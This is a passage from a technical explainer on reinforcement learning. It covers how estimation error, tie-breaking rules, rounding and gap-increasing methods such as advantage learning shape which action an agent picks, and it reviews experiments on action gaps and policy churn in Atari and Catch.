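The bias also harms learning when a goal is many steps away and discounting is slight, because successive states on the way to the goal then have nearly equal values. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that with five actions and errors of up to 0.05, repeated overestimation should make learning fail at discount factors above about 0.968. In their robot task, which also had five actions, even the best learning method they tried failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98.

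### What double Q-learning corrects

The bias arises because the same errors determine both which action looks best and how good it looks. Van Hasselt's double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, trained on separate experience. To update A, the learner finds the action with the highest estimate in A for the next state, but uses B's estimate of that action's value. Updates to B reverse the roles. If an action has the highest estimate in A because its value was overestimated, B probably doesn't contain the same error.

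Van Hasselt proved that, for a single choice among unbiased estimates, this method is correct on average exactly when the selected action is always one of the best. When all the actions are truly tied, each is one of the best, so the bias disappears. With independent errors in A and B, the estimates for the 18 buttons would center on 100 instead of 103.6. When the actions differ in value, the method can underestimate, because A sometimes selects a worse action.

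Double DQN, van Hasselt and colleagues' version of double Q-learning for neural networks, trains only one network and uses an older copy of it as the second set of estimates. The copy shares many of the network's errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) argue that overestimation therefore persists. They train two sets of estimates that supply each other's targets, which reduced overestimation more than Double DQN did on Atari games.

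These methods correct the level of the estimates, but the order of tied actions still depends on error. If all 18 buttons receive new, independent errors in each round, the highest-ranked button has a 1 in 18 chance of staying highest in the next round, whether the estimates center on 100 or 103.6.

### Advantage learning at a true tie

Gap-increasing operators change the differences between estimates directly. The best-known example is *advantage learning*, which Leemon Baird proposed in the 1990s and Bellemare and colleagues put into the form

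new Q(s, a) = Bellman update − α × [highest Q in s − Q(s, a)].

The weight α (alpha) is at least 0 and less than 1. The bracket is zero for the greedy action, so its update is unchanged. The update for every other action is reduced by α times the gap between its estimated value and the greedy action's. The operator based on the assumption that an agent will repeat its action is a special case, in which α equals γ times the chance of returning to the same state. A machine with only one state always returns to it, so α equals γ.

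Bellemare and colleagues proved two properties of such operators, for estimates without approximation error. The operators are *optimality-preserving*: the highest estimate in each state converges to the true optimal value, and the estimates for inferior actions end up below it. They are also *gap-increasing*: the gap between each action's estimate and the highest one ends up at least as large as the true gap. Kozuno and colleagues showed that in advantage learning every gap converges to exactly 1/(1 − α) times its true size. With α = 0.9, the gap of 1 on the original two-button machine becomes 10. A gap of 0 stays 0, so advantage learning cannot turn a true tie into a lasting preference without some source of error.

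It does make accidental preferences last longer. When both buttons pay 1, their Bellman updates are identical, because both equal 1 plus the discounted highest estimate. An ordinary full update therefore erases any earlier difference between them. Under advantage learning, only the bracket differs between the buttons, and subtracting one update from the other leaves

new Q(left) − new Q(right) = α × [Q(left) − Q(right)].

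With α = 0.9, an initial difference of 1 takes 22 rounds to fall below 0.1.

Suppose next that every update adds an independent, normally distributed error to each estimate. The difference between the buttons' estimates is then α times the old difference plus new noise. Once the distribution of this difference stops changing, the difference changes sign in a given round with probability arccos(α)/π, and its typical size is 1/√(1 − α²) times that of the new noise.

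| α | Rounds in which the greedy button changes | Average rounds between changes | Typical false gap, relative to the ordinary update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary update) | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 3 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 7 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 22 | 7.1 |

An agent trained with a high α would therefore have larger gaps between its estimated action values, and change its highest-valued action less often, than one trained with ordinary updates, even when all its actions are equally good. Schaul and colleagues did find less policy churn with advantage learning, but in games where many of the differences between actions were real.

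The same memory also helps the learner rank nearly tied actions correctly. Suppose left is better by 0.01 and the errors again have a standard deviation of 0.02. With ordinary updates, left has the higher estimate in about 64% of rounds. Setting α = 0.9 multiplies the true gap by 10 but the noise by only 2.3, so left has the higher estimate in about 94% of rounds.

This advantage depends on the errors varying independently from round to round. If the network always overrates left by 0.01 relative to right, advantage learning widens that error to 0.1, just as it would a real difference. In the performance bound from Kozuno and colleagues, an error made j rounds ago still has weight αʲ, so persistent errors accumulate.

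Bellemare and colleagues suggested that larger gaps might also reduce maximization bias, which is strongest when estimates are close together. At a true tie, the larger accidental gaps do reduce it. On the machine with 18 buttons, raising α from 0 to 0.9 reduces the excess in the highest estimate from 3.6 to about 0.8. Advantage learning still overestimates, as Kozuno and colleagues say. Their method replaces the maximum with a softer maximum, between the highest estimate and the average. Moving towards the average removes bias at a true tie, but it mixes the values of bad actions into the target when actions really differ.

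Other gap-increasing methods can leave a permanent gap at a true tie. The theorem in Bellemare and colleagues guarantees a correct value for only one of several equally good actions. Their example is a "lazy" operator that, in its extreme form, changes an estimate only if the update would put that action ahead of the current best. If left is at its correct value of 100 and right is at 50, the update would raise right only to 100, level with left, so the operator skips it and right stays at 50 forever.

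### Averaging errors over many updates

Later work explains the benefits of advantage learning as a form of error averaging. *Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist, 2020) proposes adding to the reward a multiple of the logarithm of the agent's probability of taking the action. The agent chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/τ), where the *temperature* τ (tau) sets how strongly it favors higher estimates. The added term is therefore larger for actions the agent already favors.

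At a true tie, this bonus has the same effect on the estimates as advantage learning. The logarithm of an action's probability, multiplied by τ, equals its estimate minus a term shared by all actions. If the bonus has weight α, the difference between two tied actions again shrinks to α times its size each round. *Enforcing KL Regularization in General Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Learning* (2022) shows a wider equivalence between the two methods under certain conditions.

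The bonus in effect penalizes changes to the policy. With a weight of 1, the policy depends on the sum of all past action values, so independent errors partly cancel while real differences add up. A gap of 0.01 between two actions' values adds up to 1 over 100 rounds. If each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the error in the summed difference has a standard deviation of only 0.28.

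When the actions are tied, the sum consists only of error, and it grows even as the average error per round shrinks. With a temperature of 0.03, a difference of 0.28 makes the agent favor one button over the other by about 12,000 to 1. After a single round, an error difference of one standard deviation would give odds of only 2.6 to 1. Because the policy depends on the sum, a method designed to average out noise can turn an agent that chooses almost at random between equal actions into one that nearly always picks the same one.

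Early errors can have a lasting influence under this scheme. *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) notes that errors cancel only under specific conditions. They tend to be largest at the start of training, but a constant penalty gives them the same weight as later ones. The paper proposes a stronger penalty when errors are large, which reduces their weight. If actions are truly tied, the final preference would then depend less on the first few updates, though it would still be arbitrary.

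Errors in real networks are not independent from one round to the next. *StaQ* (2025) notes that each round usually starts from the previous round's network and reuses much of the same data, so it was unclear whether errors would cancel at all. In tests on simple environments, a weighted average of recent errors became smaller than the latest error as training went on, so the errors partly cancelled. Correlated errors would also make the greedy button change less often than the table suggests. If the error in the difference between two tied buttons has a correlation of 0.5 from one round to the next, even the ordinary update changes the greedy button in only a third of rounds.

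## How exact ties arise in software and what breaks them

A program can estimate exactly the same value for two actions whose true values differ, because it limits or rounds its estimates. The agent then chooses between them using a tie-breaking rule, which often follows the order in which a programmer listed the actions.

### Estimates that reach a limit

Some programs *clip* their estimates, replacing any value above the ceiling with the ceiling. In the original two-button machine, where only the left button gives a reward, errors might push the estimates up to 103.6 for left and 102.6 for right. These are in the correct order, but clipping sets both to 100, so the program can no longer rank them.

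Clipping state values instead of action values does less damage, because only differences in later rewards can disappear. Kolomeytsev's method in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* computes an action's value from the immediate reward and the clipped value of the next state. On the two-button machine, this gives the correct values of 100 and 99, however far the unclipped values overshot. The tasks in the paper last a fixed number of steps, so the limit falls as the end approaches. With ten steps left and γ = 0.99, an agent can collect at most 9.56, so the program clips the estimate there.

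Clipping can also stop a learner from correcting an estimate. Kolomeytsev's algorithm adjusts the network to bring its clipped output closer to the target. If the raw output is 103, the limit is 100 and the target is 99, a slightly lower raw output would still clip to 100, so the calculated adjustment is zero. The estimate can then fall only as a side effect of training on other states.

A smoother way to enforce a limit is to pass the network's output x through a *sigmoid* function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises from 0 to 1, and multiply the result by 100. This keeps the actions in order but squeezes their values together near the ceiling, so inputs of 10 and 12 give 99.9955 and 99.9994. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of any input above about 17 rounds to exactly 1, so inputs of 18 and 30 both give 100. Training with a squared error then has the same problem as clipping, because it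 multiplies each adjustment by σ(1 − σ), where σ is the sigmoid's output, and this is zero when σ is 1. If either action stopped earning reward, its estimate would stay at 100.

*Distributional* learners estimate the probability of each possible return instead of only the average. An early and well-known one, C51, allowed 51 possible returns, evenly spaced from −10 to 10, and counted anything higher as 10. That limit is far too low for a game that pays up to 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, where the ceiling is 100. Suppose left pays 1 and right pays 0.2, and the estimate for the next state has reached the limit. The targets are

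left: 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, counted as 10

right: 0.2 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.1, counted as 10.

The true gap is 0.8, and an agent that always pressed right would lose 80 out of 100. More training can't break the tie, because the targets are equal. Any two rewards of at least 0.1 produce the same tie. If right gave no reward, its target would be 9.9, and the learner would still rank left higher.

### Rounding

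Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of significant digits, so the gaps between the numbers they can store are wider for large numbers than for small ones. The standard format for neural networks uses 32 bits per number. Programs often use shorter formats to save time and memory, including the ordinary 16-bit format and bfloat16, which also uses 16 bits but covers a wider range with less precision.

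| Discount factor | Ceiling | Spacing at the ceiling, 32-bit | 16-bit | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.00000095 | 0.0078 | 0.0625 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0000076 | 0.0625 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.000061 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.00098 | 8 | 64 |

The neglected reward source had action values of 100 and 99.9901, a gap of 0.0099. Only the 32-bit format stores them as different numbers; float16 and bfloat16 round both to 100. For other pairs of values near 100 with the same gap, float16 stores two different numbers about 16% of the time, and the stored gap is then 0.0625, more than six times the true gap. Bfloat16 stores two different numbers about 2% of the time.

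With less discounting, rounding can erase a difference of an entire reward. At a discount factor of 0.999, the original machine's buttons are worth 1,000 and 999, and bfloat16 stores both as 1,000.

Rounding can also make false saturation permanent. In the earlier example, a learner with estimates of 99.98 and 99.99 needed only one press to learn that pressing right earned no reward. In bfloat16, both estimates round to 100. Pressing right produces a target of 99, and a learner that moves a tenth of the way there arrives at 99.9, which rounds back to 100, so it could press right forever without changing its estimate. In the ordinary 16-bit format, 99.9 rounds to 99.875, which is low enough for the learner to switch to left. Many deep learning programs avoid this problem by keeping the network's weights in 32 bits and using a shorter format only for intermediate calculations, although the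 outputs can still tie.

Designers can avoid much of the rounding by subtracting 1 from every reward. Tending the source is then worth 0 and neglecting it once is worth −0.0099. All three formats easily separate these values because the numbers they can represent are closer together near zero. This works only if the agent keeps receiving −1 at every step after the source fails. If failure ended the episode, every action would be worth exactly 0, including those that break the source.

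Exact ties are much rarer in 32-bit networks than in 16-bit ones. Suppose two actions are both worth 100, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The two estimates are equal about once in 9,000 comparisons in 32-bit arithmetic, about 78% of the time in float16, and practically always in bfloat16. Estimation errors therefore nearly always determine which action a 32-bit agent chooses, while a bfloat16 agent almost always has to use its tie-breaking rule.

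### How programs choose among tied actions

Most programs find the greedy action with a function named argmax, which returns the position of the highest number in a list. In NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, argmax returns the first position if several numbers tie for highest. The deep learning library PyTorch follows the same rule, according to its *torch.argmax* documentation. Both libraries count positions from 0, so an agent whose actions are all tied takes action 0.

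PyTorch's argmax has not always returned the first of several tied positions. In the forum thread *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, a user of version 1.6.0 reported that it returned position 3, the last one, for a list of four zeros. Someone recalled in a reply that later versions fixed this. In *Inconsistent results of torch.argmax with tensors that have duplicated values*, a user of version 1.0.0 ran argmax on a list whose highest value was at positions 1 and 3, and got 3 on a CPU and 1 on a GPU. According to the documentation of MindSpore, another deep learning library, the result on Ascend chips may not be the first position. A software update or a change of hardware can therefore make a tied agent choose a different action without any change in what it has learned.

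Other programs choose at random among the tied actions. Pierré, in *Frozenlake benchmark*, gives code that collects every action whose estimate exactly equals the highest and picks one of them. If one estimate is higher than the rest by a single rounding step, the program takes that action every time.

The same code uses argmax to draw a map of the learned policy, with an arrow on each tile. According to a comment, action 0 means "left", so tiles where the agent had learned nothing would get a left arrow. The code therefore leaves out arrows where the highest estimate is practically zero. This filter would miss ties at the ceiling. If all the estimates were tied there, the map would show the agent always going left, even though it actually moved at random.

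An ε-greedy agent breaks ties only on the steps when it isn't exploring. With ε = 0.1 and three tied actions, an agent that breaks ties by taking the first action listed chooses it on 93.3% of steps and each of the others on 3.3%. Programmers often switch exploration off for testing, as the tutorial code in Farama Foundation's *Training an Agent* does, and the agent then always takes the first action listed. Observers could easily mistake this for a change in the agent's preferences.

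A *softmax* policy, which chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/τ) at a temperature τ, needs no tie-breaking rule. With two actions, it takes the better one with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−gap/τ)).

The agent chooses the better action 95% of the time when the gap is three times the temperature, 73% when the two are equal and 52.5% when the gap is a tenth of the temperature. With the gap of 0.0099 and a temperature of 0.1, its choice is therefore close to chance. The designer would have to lower the temperature to about 0.0034 to reach 95%.

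Small errors also change a softmax policy only slightly, while they can completely reverse a greedy one. For this reason, *Optimal Value Inference for Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the maximum in the Bellman update with a softmax to avoid the problems that ties cause for confidence intervals.

### What action 0 does

The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for training agents on Atari games, lists 18 joystick actions. Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* describes action 0 as "No operation, do nothing". An agent that picks the first action when all are tied would do nothing in these games, only because of how the actions are numbered.

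Farama Foundation's *Environments* lists eight games, including Breakout and Tennis, that stay frozen until the player presses a button. Until then, no reward arrives and the episode doesn't end. If the actions' estimated values are exactly tied on the opening screen, an agent that breaks ties by taking the first action, which is to do nothing, will stay there. One that breaks ties at random will soon press the button. To add randomness, the software by default repeats the previous action 25% of the time, whatever the agent chooses. This doesn't help the idle agent, because its previous action was also to do nothing.

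Other environments put something else first:

| Environment | Action 0 | Result of repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games | No operation | The joystick stays still |
| Blackjack | Stand | The agent never takes another card |
| MiniGrid, a set of small mazes | Turn left | The agent spins on the spot |
| Frozen Lake | Move left | The agent usually slides into a hole |
| Cart-pole, a balancing task | Push the cart left | The pole soon falls |

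The MiniGrid numbering comes from a Raman Research Institute teaching notebook, and the cart-pole numbering comes from the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage*. In cart-pole, every step with the pole upright earns a reward of 1, but the two actions differ in value because the episode ends if the pole falls.

In Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, an agent crosses a grid of ice and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, including falling into a hole, which ends the episode. The ice is slippery by default, so an agent that tries to go left moves left, up or down with equal probability. The agent starts in the top left corner of a four-by-four map, with a hole at the bottom of the left column. An agent that always chose left would fall in after 18 steps on average if there were no time limit, and it would almost never last the 100 steps allowed.

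In this case, all the actions tie at the lowest possible value. A new learner estimates 0 for each action, and falling into the hole doesn't change those estimates. If it took the first action at every tie and never explored, it would fall into the same hole in every episode. If the ice weren't slippery, the same agent would keep trying to move left into the wall and stay in place until time ran out.

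### A corridor with reward everywhere

The effects of numbering are easiest to compare in a corridor with ten cells on each side of the starting cell. The agent can go left, stay or go right, and walking into an end wall leaves it in place. Every step gives a reward of 1, so with γ = 0.99 all three actions are always worth 100.

| Rule | What the agent does | Cells visited |
|---|---|---|
| First action, with "stay" numbered 0 | Never moves | 1 |
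| First action, with "left" numbered 0 | Reaches the left end in 10 steps and keeps pushing against the wall | 11 |
| Fresh random choice at each step | Wanders, first reaching an end after 150 steps on average | All 21, after 780 steps on average |

All three agents earn exactly the same reward. In the long run, the random agent spends an equal share of its time in every cell.

Suppose a neural network's errors give each cell its own favored action, independently of the other cells, and never change. The agent stops for good when it enters a cell where the favored action is to stay. If the favored actions in two neighboring cells point towards each other, it goes back and forth between them. It visits only about two cells on average. Real networks tend to make similar errors for similar states, so they might favor the same action along a whole stretch of corridor, and the agent would travel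 further. If training keeps changing the errors, the agent's path looks more like random wandering.

Now suppose some cells contain a glass vase that breaks when the agent walks in, and the reward stays at 1 regardless. The agent that always stays breaks nothing. The agent that always goes left breaks every vase on the left within ten steps and none on the right. The random agent eventually breaks them all, taking 108 steps on average to reach a vase three cells from the start.

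The reward function can't prevent any of this, because it doesn't depend on the vases. Listing "stay" first would protect them, but only if the estimates are exactly equal and the agent never explores. If the staying agent picks a random action on 10% of steps, it still enters every cell, after 7,800 steps on average. If it never explores but its errors put "left" ahead by one rounding step in every cell, it walks to the left end. A small penalty for moving keeps the agent still more dependably, provided that the penalty is more than twice the largest estimation error.

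### Continuous actions

A program cannot list every action when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. Finding the greedy action then means searching a whole range for the action with the highest value, which is difficult, as Chan, Silva and colleagues explain in *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021). Many methods instead train two networks. The *critic* estimates the value of an action, and the *actor* produces the action to take. In deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a widely used algorithm, training moves the actor's output in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, by an amount proportional to the slope.

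If the critic's estimate is flat around the actor's current action, the slope there is zero and the actor doesn't change, even if the estimate varies elsewhere. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (2024) points out that the update is local, so a much better action further away has no effect on it.

In *The problem with DDPG*, Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019) studied an agent on a line that could move up to 0.1 in either direction at each step. From its starting point, any step to the left earned a reward and ended the episode. DDPG still failed in about 1% of training runs after 100,000 steps. In every failed run, the actor had converged to moving 0.1 to the right, even though random exploration kept taking the agent to the reward. The critic had learned that steps to the left earned a reward, but its estimate was flat around the actor's chosen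 action. Supplying ideal behavior to learn from after 20,000 steps did not correct the actor. This is a continuous counterpart of false saturation, except that the estimates were stuck near zero instead of near the maximum.

They also removed the reward, which made every action exactly equal in value. The actor began with outputs near 0, and a perfectly flat critic would have left it there. Instead, in ten runs it moved rapidly to one end of its range, either 0.1 or −0.1, and stayed there. Since there were no real differences to learn, slopes in the imperfect critic must have pushed it. A reward fixed at its maximum also creates no real differences between actions, so a saturated agent of this type could well end up at an extreme action such as full throttle. It might even be more likely to, because its critic's estimates would have to rise from 0 to the ceiling, giving errors more time to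 move the actor.

Flat stretches can also come from the environment. The Arcade Learning Environment can accept continuous joystick positions, but according to the Farama Foundation, the software converts them into the same events as the ordinary buttons. A small change in joystick position therefore usually makes no difference to the game, and the action's true value changes in steps.

One remedy is to compare the values of randomly altered actions instead of using the slope at a single point. Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, build random variation of this kind into the Bellman update. Their method clearly outperformed DDPG in most of the tests in which they had made the rewards change in steps. The basic formula for the direction of change is the average of

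Q(a + σw) × w/σ,

where a is the actor's output, w is a random number from the standard normal distribution and σ sets how far the altered actions spread. This can find a better action beyond the edge of a flat stretch, if the edge is close enough for the random variation to cross it.

If the estimate is the same for every action, the formula averages to zero because positive and negative values of w cancel. Individual samples can still be large, though. With an estimate of 100 and σ = 0.1, a typical sample is about 1,000 in size, so a program that averaged only a few samples would move the actor at random, and higher estimates would move it more. Subtracting Q(a) from Q(a + σw) in every sample leaves the average unchanged but makes each sample zero, so the actor stays where it is.

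## Experiments measuring action gaps and changes of greedy action

Small errors, rounding and tie-breaking rules decide an agent's behavior only when its action values are close together. The values are often close in agents trained on video games, even when those agents earn far less than the maximum reward. Researchers have measured the gaps between action values and counted how often the greedy action changes during training. None of the games they used gave maximum reward for every action, but many contain long stretches in which the choice of action makes little or no difference.

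### How small the gaps are

In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) trained a Double DQN agent on the Atari game Seaquest. Across the states it visited, the agent's average estimate of state value was about 15. The average action gap, the difference between its estimates for the best and second-best actions, was about 0.04, or less than 0.3% of the average state value.

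This agent was not saturated. Agents of this type usually learn from rewards limited to 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, so the highest possible return is 100. The gap is small because an Atari agent typically chooses an action 15 times a second, and Bellemare and colleagues note that each choice has little effect on the game.

A gap of 0.04 between estimates could come from estimation error alone. Seaquest has 18 actions. If all 18 were equally good and each estimate had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.085, the highest estimate would exceed the second highest by 0.04 on average. That standard deviation is less than 0.6% of the state value. Wang and colleagues mention the gap in passing, for one game. They give no measure of spread, so the average could also combine many ties with a few states in which the choice matters a lot.

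*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* raises the concern that a little noise in the updates could reorder the actions and make the policy switch abruptly. Its dueling network computes one number for the state and a separate set for the differences between actions, then adds them. In the driving game Enduro, the computed differences depended on the image mainly when a car was immediately ahead, which is when steering matters. In a small maze with five actions, the dueling network and an ordinary one learned about equally fast. With five or fifteen extra actions that did nothing, the dueling network estimated the values more accurately. It also outscored an ordinary network of similar size on 43 of 57 Atari games.

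The dueling network's advantage may have depended on the training methods of the time. In *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026) found that it no longer beat an ordinary DQN when both used a newer optimizer and a different error measure, though they caution that a firm conclusion would take more tuning. They propose a simpler change, an extra output layer that multiplies the mean of the network's raw outputs by a fixed factor and keeps the differences between them the same. With a factor of 3, raw outputs of 3 and 1 become 7 and 5. They used a factor of 19 for games with 18 actions, so raw outputs of only about 5.26 would represent 18 actions worth 100 each.

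They trained agents with and without this layer on 57 Atari games, five times per game, and divided each agent's average gap by its average action value. This relative gap was larger with the layer in a large majority of games. Some of the increase may come from lower average action values, because the layer also reduced overestimation in every game. Nagarajan and colleagues say they have no mechanistic explanation for the effect on gaps.

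### Training agents to have larger gaps

If small action gaps cause bad choices, widening them should improve play. Bellemare and colleagues tested this by replacing DQN's update with advantage learning, or with a variant called *persistent advantage learning* that also favors repeating the same action. They chose the weight α on five Atari games, then tested the methods on 55 more, training each agent for 100 million frames in ten trials per game. They used the simulator's default setting, which sometimes repeats the previous action at random.

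| Method | Games with significantly higher scores than DQN | Games with significantly lower scores | Median gain in longer runs | Mean gain in longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage learning | 37 of 60 | 1 | 8.4% | 27.0% |
| Persistent advantage learning | 35 of 60 | 1 | 9.1% | 32.5% |

The longer runs lasted 200 million frames, with three trials per game and no random repetition. The mean gains are much larger than the median gains because a few games improved enormously. In Asterix, for instance, the best score rose from about 6,100 with DQN to 12,900 with advantage learning and 19,600 with the persistent variant. In Pong, DQN was already close to the maximum score of 21, and all three methods scored between 19.6 and 19.8.

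The researchers recorded a DQN agent playing one episode of Space Invaders and used all three trained networks to evaluate the same states. The two gap-increasing methods produced much larger gaps than DQN and lower, more realistic state values. One episode is limited evidence, and the larger gaps do not by themselves show that the networks had learned more about the game, since advantage learning enlarges real gaps by design. The higher scores are better evidence that some of the differences DQN failed to resolve were real, because choosing between truly tied actions cannot affect the score.

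A simulated bicycle task showed the effect of poorly resolved action gaps more clearly. The agent had to stay upright and ride to a goal a kilometer away, choosing an action every hundredth of a second. Bellemare and colleagues stored its action values only at the points of a coarse grid and interpolated between them. Each cell covered 36 degrees of the angle to the goal, while one step typically changed that angle by less than 0.18 degrees. In the early rounds, ordinary updates produced policies that circled the goal forever. The operator based on the assumption that the agent will repeat its action produced successful rides much sooner. On an even coarser grid, ordinary updates never produced a policy that reached the goal.

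### How often the greedy action changes

Schaul and colleagues measured policy churn by comparing a network with a copy of it from one update earlier. They took a batch of states from the agent's stored experience and calculated the share in which the highest-valued action had changed.

"The Phenomenon of Policy Churn" reports experiments with two agents on 15 Atari games, with three training runs per game. The Double DQN agent had 1.7 million weights and learned from 32 stored transitions at a time. The other agent, a variant of R2D2, had 5.5 million weights, a form of memory and batches of 2,560. A single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for Double DQN and about 6% for R2D2. Practitioners had expected much slower change. More than 50 of them, including three of DQN's inventors, were asked how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and their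 median answer was 1,000.

At 9% per update, the greedy action in an average state changes once every 11 updates. Double DQN makes one update for every 16 frames, so this is about once every three seconds of play. Over the ten million updates of a full training run, the greedy action changes nearly a million times per state.

The changes are probably not spread evenly across states. When Schaul and colleagues compared R2D2 networks further apart in training, the share of states with a different greedy action rose quickly and then leveled off, generally between 20% and 60%. The policy had not changed much more after 100 updates than after 20. They consider this consistent with churn affecting only some states. By comparison, an agent that chose again at random among 18 tied actions in every state would change its action in 94% of them.

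Churn continued after the agents had stopped improving. In Pong, Double DQN reached arguably optimal play, yet each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states. Changes on this scale can leave the score unchanged if they stay within the policy's null space. When the researchers turned off random exploration after the opening phase of training, churn in Pong eventually seemed to decay, though they do not explain why. Without exploratory moves, the stored experience would consist increasingly of the agent's greedy actions, and a learner that updates only its greedy action has fewer opportunities to switch. Churn was also measured on that stored experience, so the decline may partly reflect a narrower range of states.

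In many games, Double DQN performed well without random exploration, because its greedy policy changed so often that it still tried a variety of actions. With random exploration still off, the researchers then removed this variety by having the agent act on a copy of its network that they refreshed only every 7,500 updates. Performance collapsed in most games. R2D2 depended more on random exploration and did worse without it in about half the games. An agent with tied actions could therefore behave quite variably while learning, even if its program contains no random choices, and become repetitive when training ends.

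### Where the changes occur in Catch

Atari games have too many states for researchers to compute exact action values, so they can't tell whether a change of greedy action in Pong is a mistake, a correction or a switch between equally good moves. Catch is small enough for researchers to distinguish these cases. In this game, a ball falls down a grid, and the player moves a paddle left or right, or leaves it still, to catch the ball.

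If the ball is one column to the left of the paddle and four steps from landing, the agent can move left, wait or move right and still catch it. The ball lands at the same moment in each case, so discounting makes no difference and all three actions have exactly the same optimal value. If the ball is only one step from landing, the agent can catch it only by moving left. The action gap is positive only in states like this, where the agent has no time to spare.

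Most states of the game have more than one optimal action. As long as the ball is still within reach, each of these actions preserves the largest available return. These ties are a local version of the saturated agent's problem.

Schaul and colleagues trained a small DQN-like agent on Catch 1,000 times, each time from a different random starting point. Its network had three hidden layers of 25 units, and the agent acted at random 10% of the time. They counted a run as successful once the greedy policy achieved the maximum score in 100 test episodes, and continued training long after that. They compared churn in states whose optimal action gap was zero with churn in states where the choice of action mattered.

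Late in training, the greedy action changed mostly in states with an action gap of zero, where the networks kept reordering equally good actions. In the critical states, where the choice of action affected the score, changes became less and less frequent.

When the paddle is already against the left wall, moving left and staying still have the same effect. When the ball was just above a paddle in this position, churn was relatively low early in training and for a while after the agent had mastered the game, but it later became relatively high. The authors presume that the network took this long to learn that the two actions were equivalent. If so, better estimates increased churn by removing a false gap that had kept one action ranked first.

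Churn also depends on how often the agent visits a state. Every episode began with the paddle in the center, and those starting states had disproportionately high churn. The difference disappeared when the researchers placed the paddle at random. A tied state that the agent rarely visits may therefore keep the same greedy action for longer than one it visits constantly.

In another set of runs on Catch, the researchers trained networks to copy an optimal policy instead of learning from reward. Churn remained high after the network had mastered the game if the policy broke ties at random, but was low if the policy always broke them the same way. With random tie-breaking, the same state has different correct answers at different times, so the network has no stable choice to learn. With a fixed rule, the network learns the rule as though it were part of the task. These results may not carry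 over to agents that learn action values, because the networks were imitating a policy.

### Whether small gaps explain churn

Results on Catch suggest that churn may occur because small errors keep reordering actions with nearly equal values. Schaul and colleagues tested this explanation on five Atari games by switching to advantage learning, which increased the gaps between action values and substantially reduced churn. Among agents trained with the same method, those with larger gaps also tended to have less churn. The effect of advantage learning is not conclusive evidence for the explanation, because the method also makes accidental preferences between tied actions last longer.

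In a second test, the researchers examined which actions replaced which. R2D2 could always choose from all 18 joystick actions, although many games respond to only a few. In Pong, only up, down and doing nothing have distinct effects. The greedy action did not mostly switch between actions with the same effect, as it would have if churn came from redundant actions. When the researchers gave the agent three copies of every action, 54 in all, without marking the copies as identical, the changes again did not occur mainly between copies.

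This result is compatible with Catch, where two actions can have different effects but the same value, as moving left and waiting do when the ball is high. The Atari test rules out redundant buttons as the main cause of churn, but not near ties between moves that do different things. It also shows that a network may treat two actions differently even when their consequences are identical. An agent whose actions all have the same value may still rank them in ways unrelated to which ones are duplicates.

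Other tests changed how the network learned. The researchers trained Double DQN normally for 50 million frames and then altered one part of the process at a time:

| Change after 50 million frames | Effect on churn |
|---|---|
| Learn only from data generated by a frozen copy of the agent | Remained high |
| Also replace bootstrapped targets with returns actually obtained | Remained at a similar level |
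| Train only the last layer of the network | Dropped sharply |

The first two results show that churn does not depend on the agent's own changing behavior or on moving targets. The third suggests that the deep network is the cause. With the earlier layers frozen, the estimates become a linear function of fixed features, so an update has far fewer ways to alter the values of unrelated states. Churn increased as the researchers trained more layers.

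"The Phenomenon of Policy Churn" concludes that churn probably requires both a network in which each update can affect all states and actions and a noisy learning process. The resulting disturbances are more likely to change the greedy action where action gaps are small. Slower learning reduces the disturbances. In Catch, cutting the learning rate to a tenth of its starting value lowered churn after the agent had mastered the game.

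Preliminary tests of R2D2 in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments, gave a higher average churn of about 20%. The authors suggest this may be because the agent can easily undo most actions there at the next step, which would again make the actions' values similar.

### Reducing churn within and between training runs

Tang and Berseth followed up this work in 2024 by measuring how far updates shift the estimates for states outside the training batch. They trained Double DQN on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. In Breakout, these shifts accumulated as training updates continued, and the greedy action changed in a growing share of states. Their method, CHAIN, takes a second batch of stored experience and adds a penalty to the training objective:

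penalty = average of (current estimate − estimate before the last update)².

The penalty significantly reduced both the shifts and the changes of greedy action. Over six runs per game, agents trained with it also learned faster and scored higher, most clearly in the MinAtar versions of Asterix and Seaquest.

These gains are compatible with the finding that churn helps agents explore, because Schaul and colleagues also found that far less churn was enough. Their agent kept most of the benefit when it acted on a copy of the network refreshed about every 1,000 updates. A method can therefore remove much of the churn and keep the useful variety. If actions were truly tied, CHAIN's penalty would hold their estimates close to their previous values, and so tend to keep whichever action happened to have the highest estimate as the greedy one.

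Churn is measured between successive versions of one agent, but chance can also make separately trained agents behave differently. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) address differences in behavior between training runs of the same algorithm, which can occur even when the final returns are similar. They prove that two runs with softmax policies will have similar action probabilities if the temperature is high enough relative to the largest disagreement between their value estimates.

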